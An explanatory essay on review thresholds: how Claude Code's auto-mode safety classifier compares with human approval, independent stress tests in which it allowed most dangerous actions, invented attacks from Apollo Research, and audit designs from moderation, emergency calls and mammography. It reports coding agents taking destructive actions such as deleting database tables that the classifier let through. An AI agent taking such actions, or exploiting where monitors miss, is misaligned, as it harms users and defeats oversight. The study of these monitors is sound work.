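Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare auto mode with human approval. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

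Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with unneeded prompts wearing people down, although a long session alone might do that.

The experiment counted misses by both the testers and the classifier but not the classifier's false alarms, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic's earlier test, and the company has since changed the classifier. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose command could delete a customer database.

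Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a language model graded the sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless auto-mode sessions more readily, the auto-mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

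Giving the classifier more context reduced misses in one test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic added context such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic doesn't report how this affected false alarms.

### Independent tests of auto mode

An independent stress test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, was far less favourable. It used 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as cleaning up old code branches or restarting a service. The researchers varied how specific the instructions were, how risky the job was and how much damage it could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%).

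Changing the classifier's threshold would not prevent every miss. The published rates imply that about 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode's earlier rules had already let them through. Among the actions that reached it, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from very different tests. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so auto mode often had to judge whether a vague request covered a drastic action. Anthropic says most of the misses it examined were of this kind, where the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Neither figure measures the miss rate in everyday work. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

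Checking what a command would do before approving it could help reduce both unneeded escalations and misses. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and gives the approving model a short report of the effects. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. In another, the requested database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both because the commands were exactly what the users had asked for. The report showed the damage, and the agent then found a safe way to do each job.

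With the report, the typical decision took 3.2 seconds instead of 3.3, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. Two cases show how such a report can prevent a miss, but they don't establish how often it would do so or how many harmless commands it would clear.

### Calls that software answers first

Emergency call centres can also put software between the caller and the dispatcher. In Craighead County, Arkansas, this cut the number of calls dispatchers had to take by 56%, but the software wrongly sent some people reporting crashes to an online service. Police forces in the UK have run trials on 101, their non-emergency number.

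A drop in calls, like a shorter review queue, can't show whether the remedy reduced unneeded escalation without missing more people who needed help. Some of the diverted callers didn't need a dispatcher, but others did. A call centre could find out by ringing back a random sample of diverted callers within a few minutes, and by counting how many diverted callers soon dial the emergency number.

### Making a higher threshold checkable

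A team can estimate much of the damage from a higher threshold before raising it. On the imaginary platform, the higher threshold would exclude 3,070 items that moderators now review. From moderators' past verdicts on similar items, the team could estimate that about 100 of these are harmful. It can't make the same estimate before lowering the threshold, because nobody has reviewed the items below it.

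After the change, moderators no longer give those verdicts, and only random audits can replace them. Suppose the platform mixes a random tenth of the newly excluded items into the ordinary queue, so that moderators review them with the usual care. The audit would take 307 reviews, a tenth of the number the higher threshold saved, and should find about ten harmful items. If it found 20, the team would have good reason to think that something had changed, since chance alone would produce that many only about once in 300 audits.

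The team should decide beforehand which result would make it reverse the change. In MASAI, the researchers could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been no more than three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual five. They calculated that they needed 80,000 women for this check, which shows how slowly evidence about rare harms builds up. In the meantime, they watched the overall recall rate, because a fall below the clinic's earlier 2.1% could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

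Tying the threshold to reviewers' capacity keeps the queue manageable but makes audits more important. Transpara's makers calibrated its score to put about a tenth of mammograms in each band, so a clinic could predict roughly how many second readings it would need. In MASAI, the top band held 7.2%. If harm suddenly becomes more common, escalating a fixed share of cases leaves more of it below the threshold. Software that raises its threshold when the queue is long should record when it did so, and auditors should sample extra cases from those periods.

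Reviews and audits can also improve the system. In EviSearch, a reviewer's correction can become a written note that the agents consult next time. Several rounds of clarifying definitions and adding notes raised its accuracy, measured before any review of the final table, from 89.91% to 91.70% without retraining the model. One of the developers did the reviewing, so an outside user might gain less.

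MASAI's researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms together with the women's outcomes, so that they can run updated software on them. Before a new version affected any patient, they could see which known cancers it would leave to a single reader. A moderation platform could build a similar archive, but it would have to include the audited items as well as the escalated ones. Otherwise every harmful item in the archive would be one the old software had caught.
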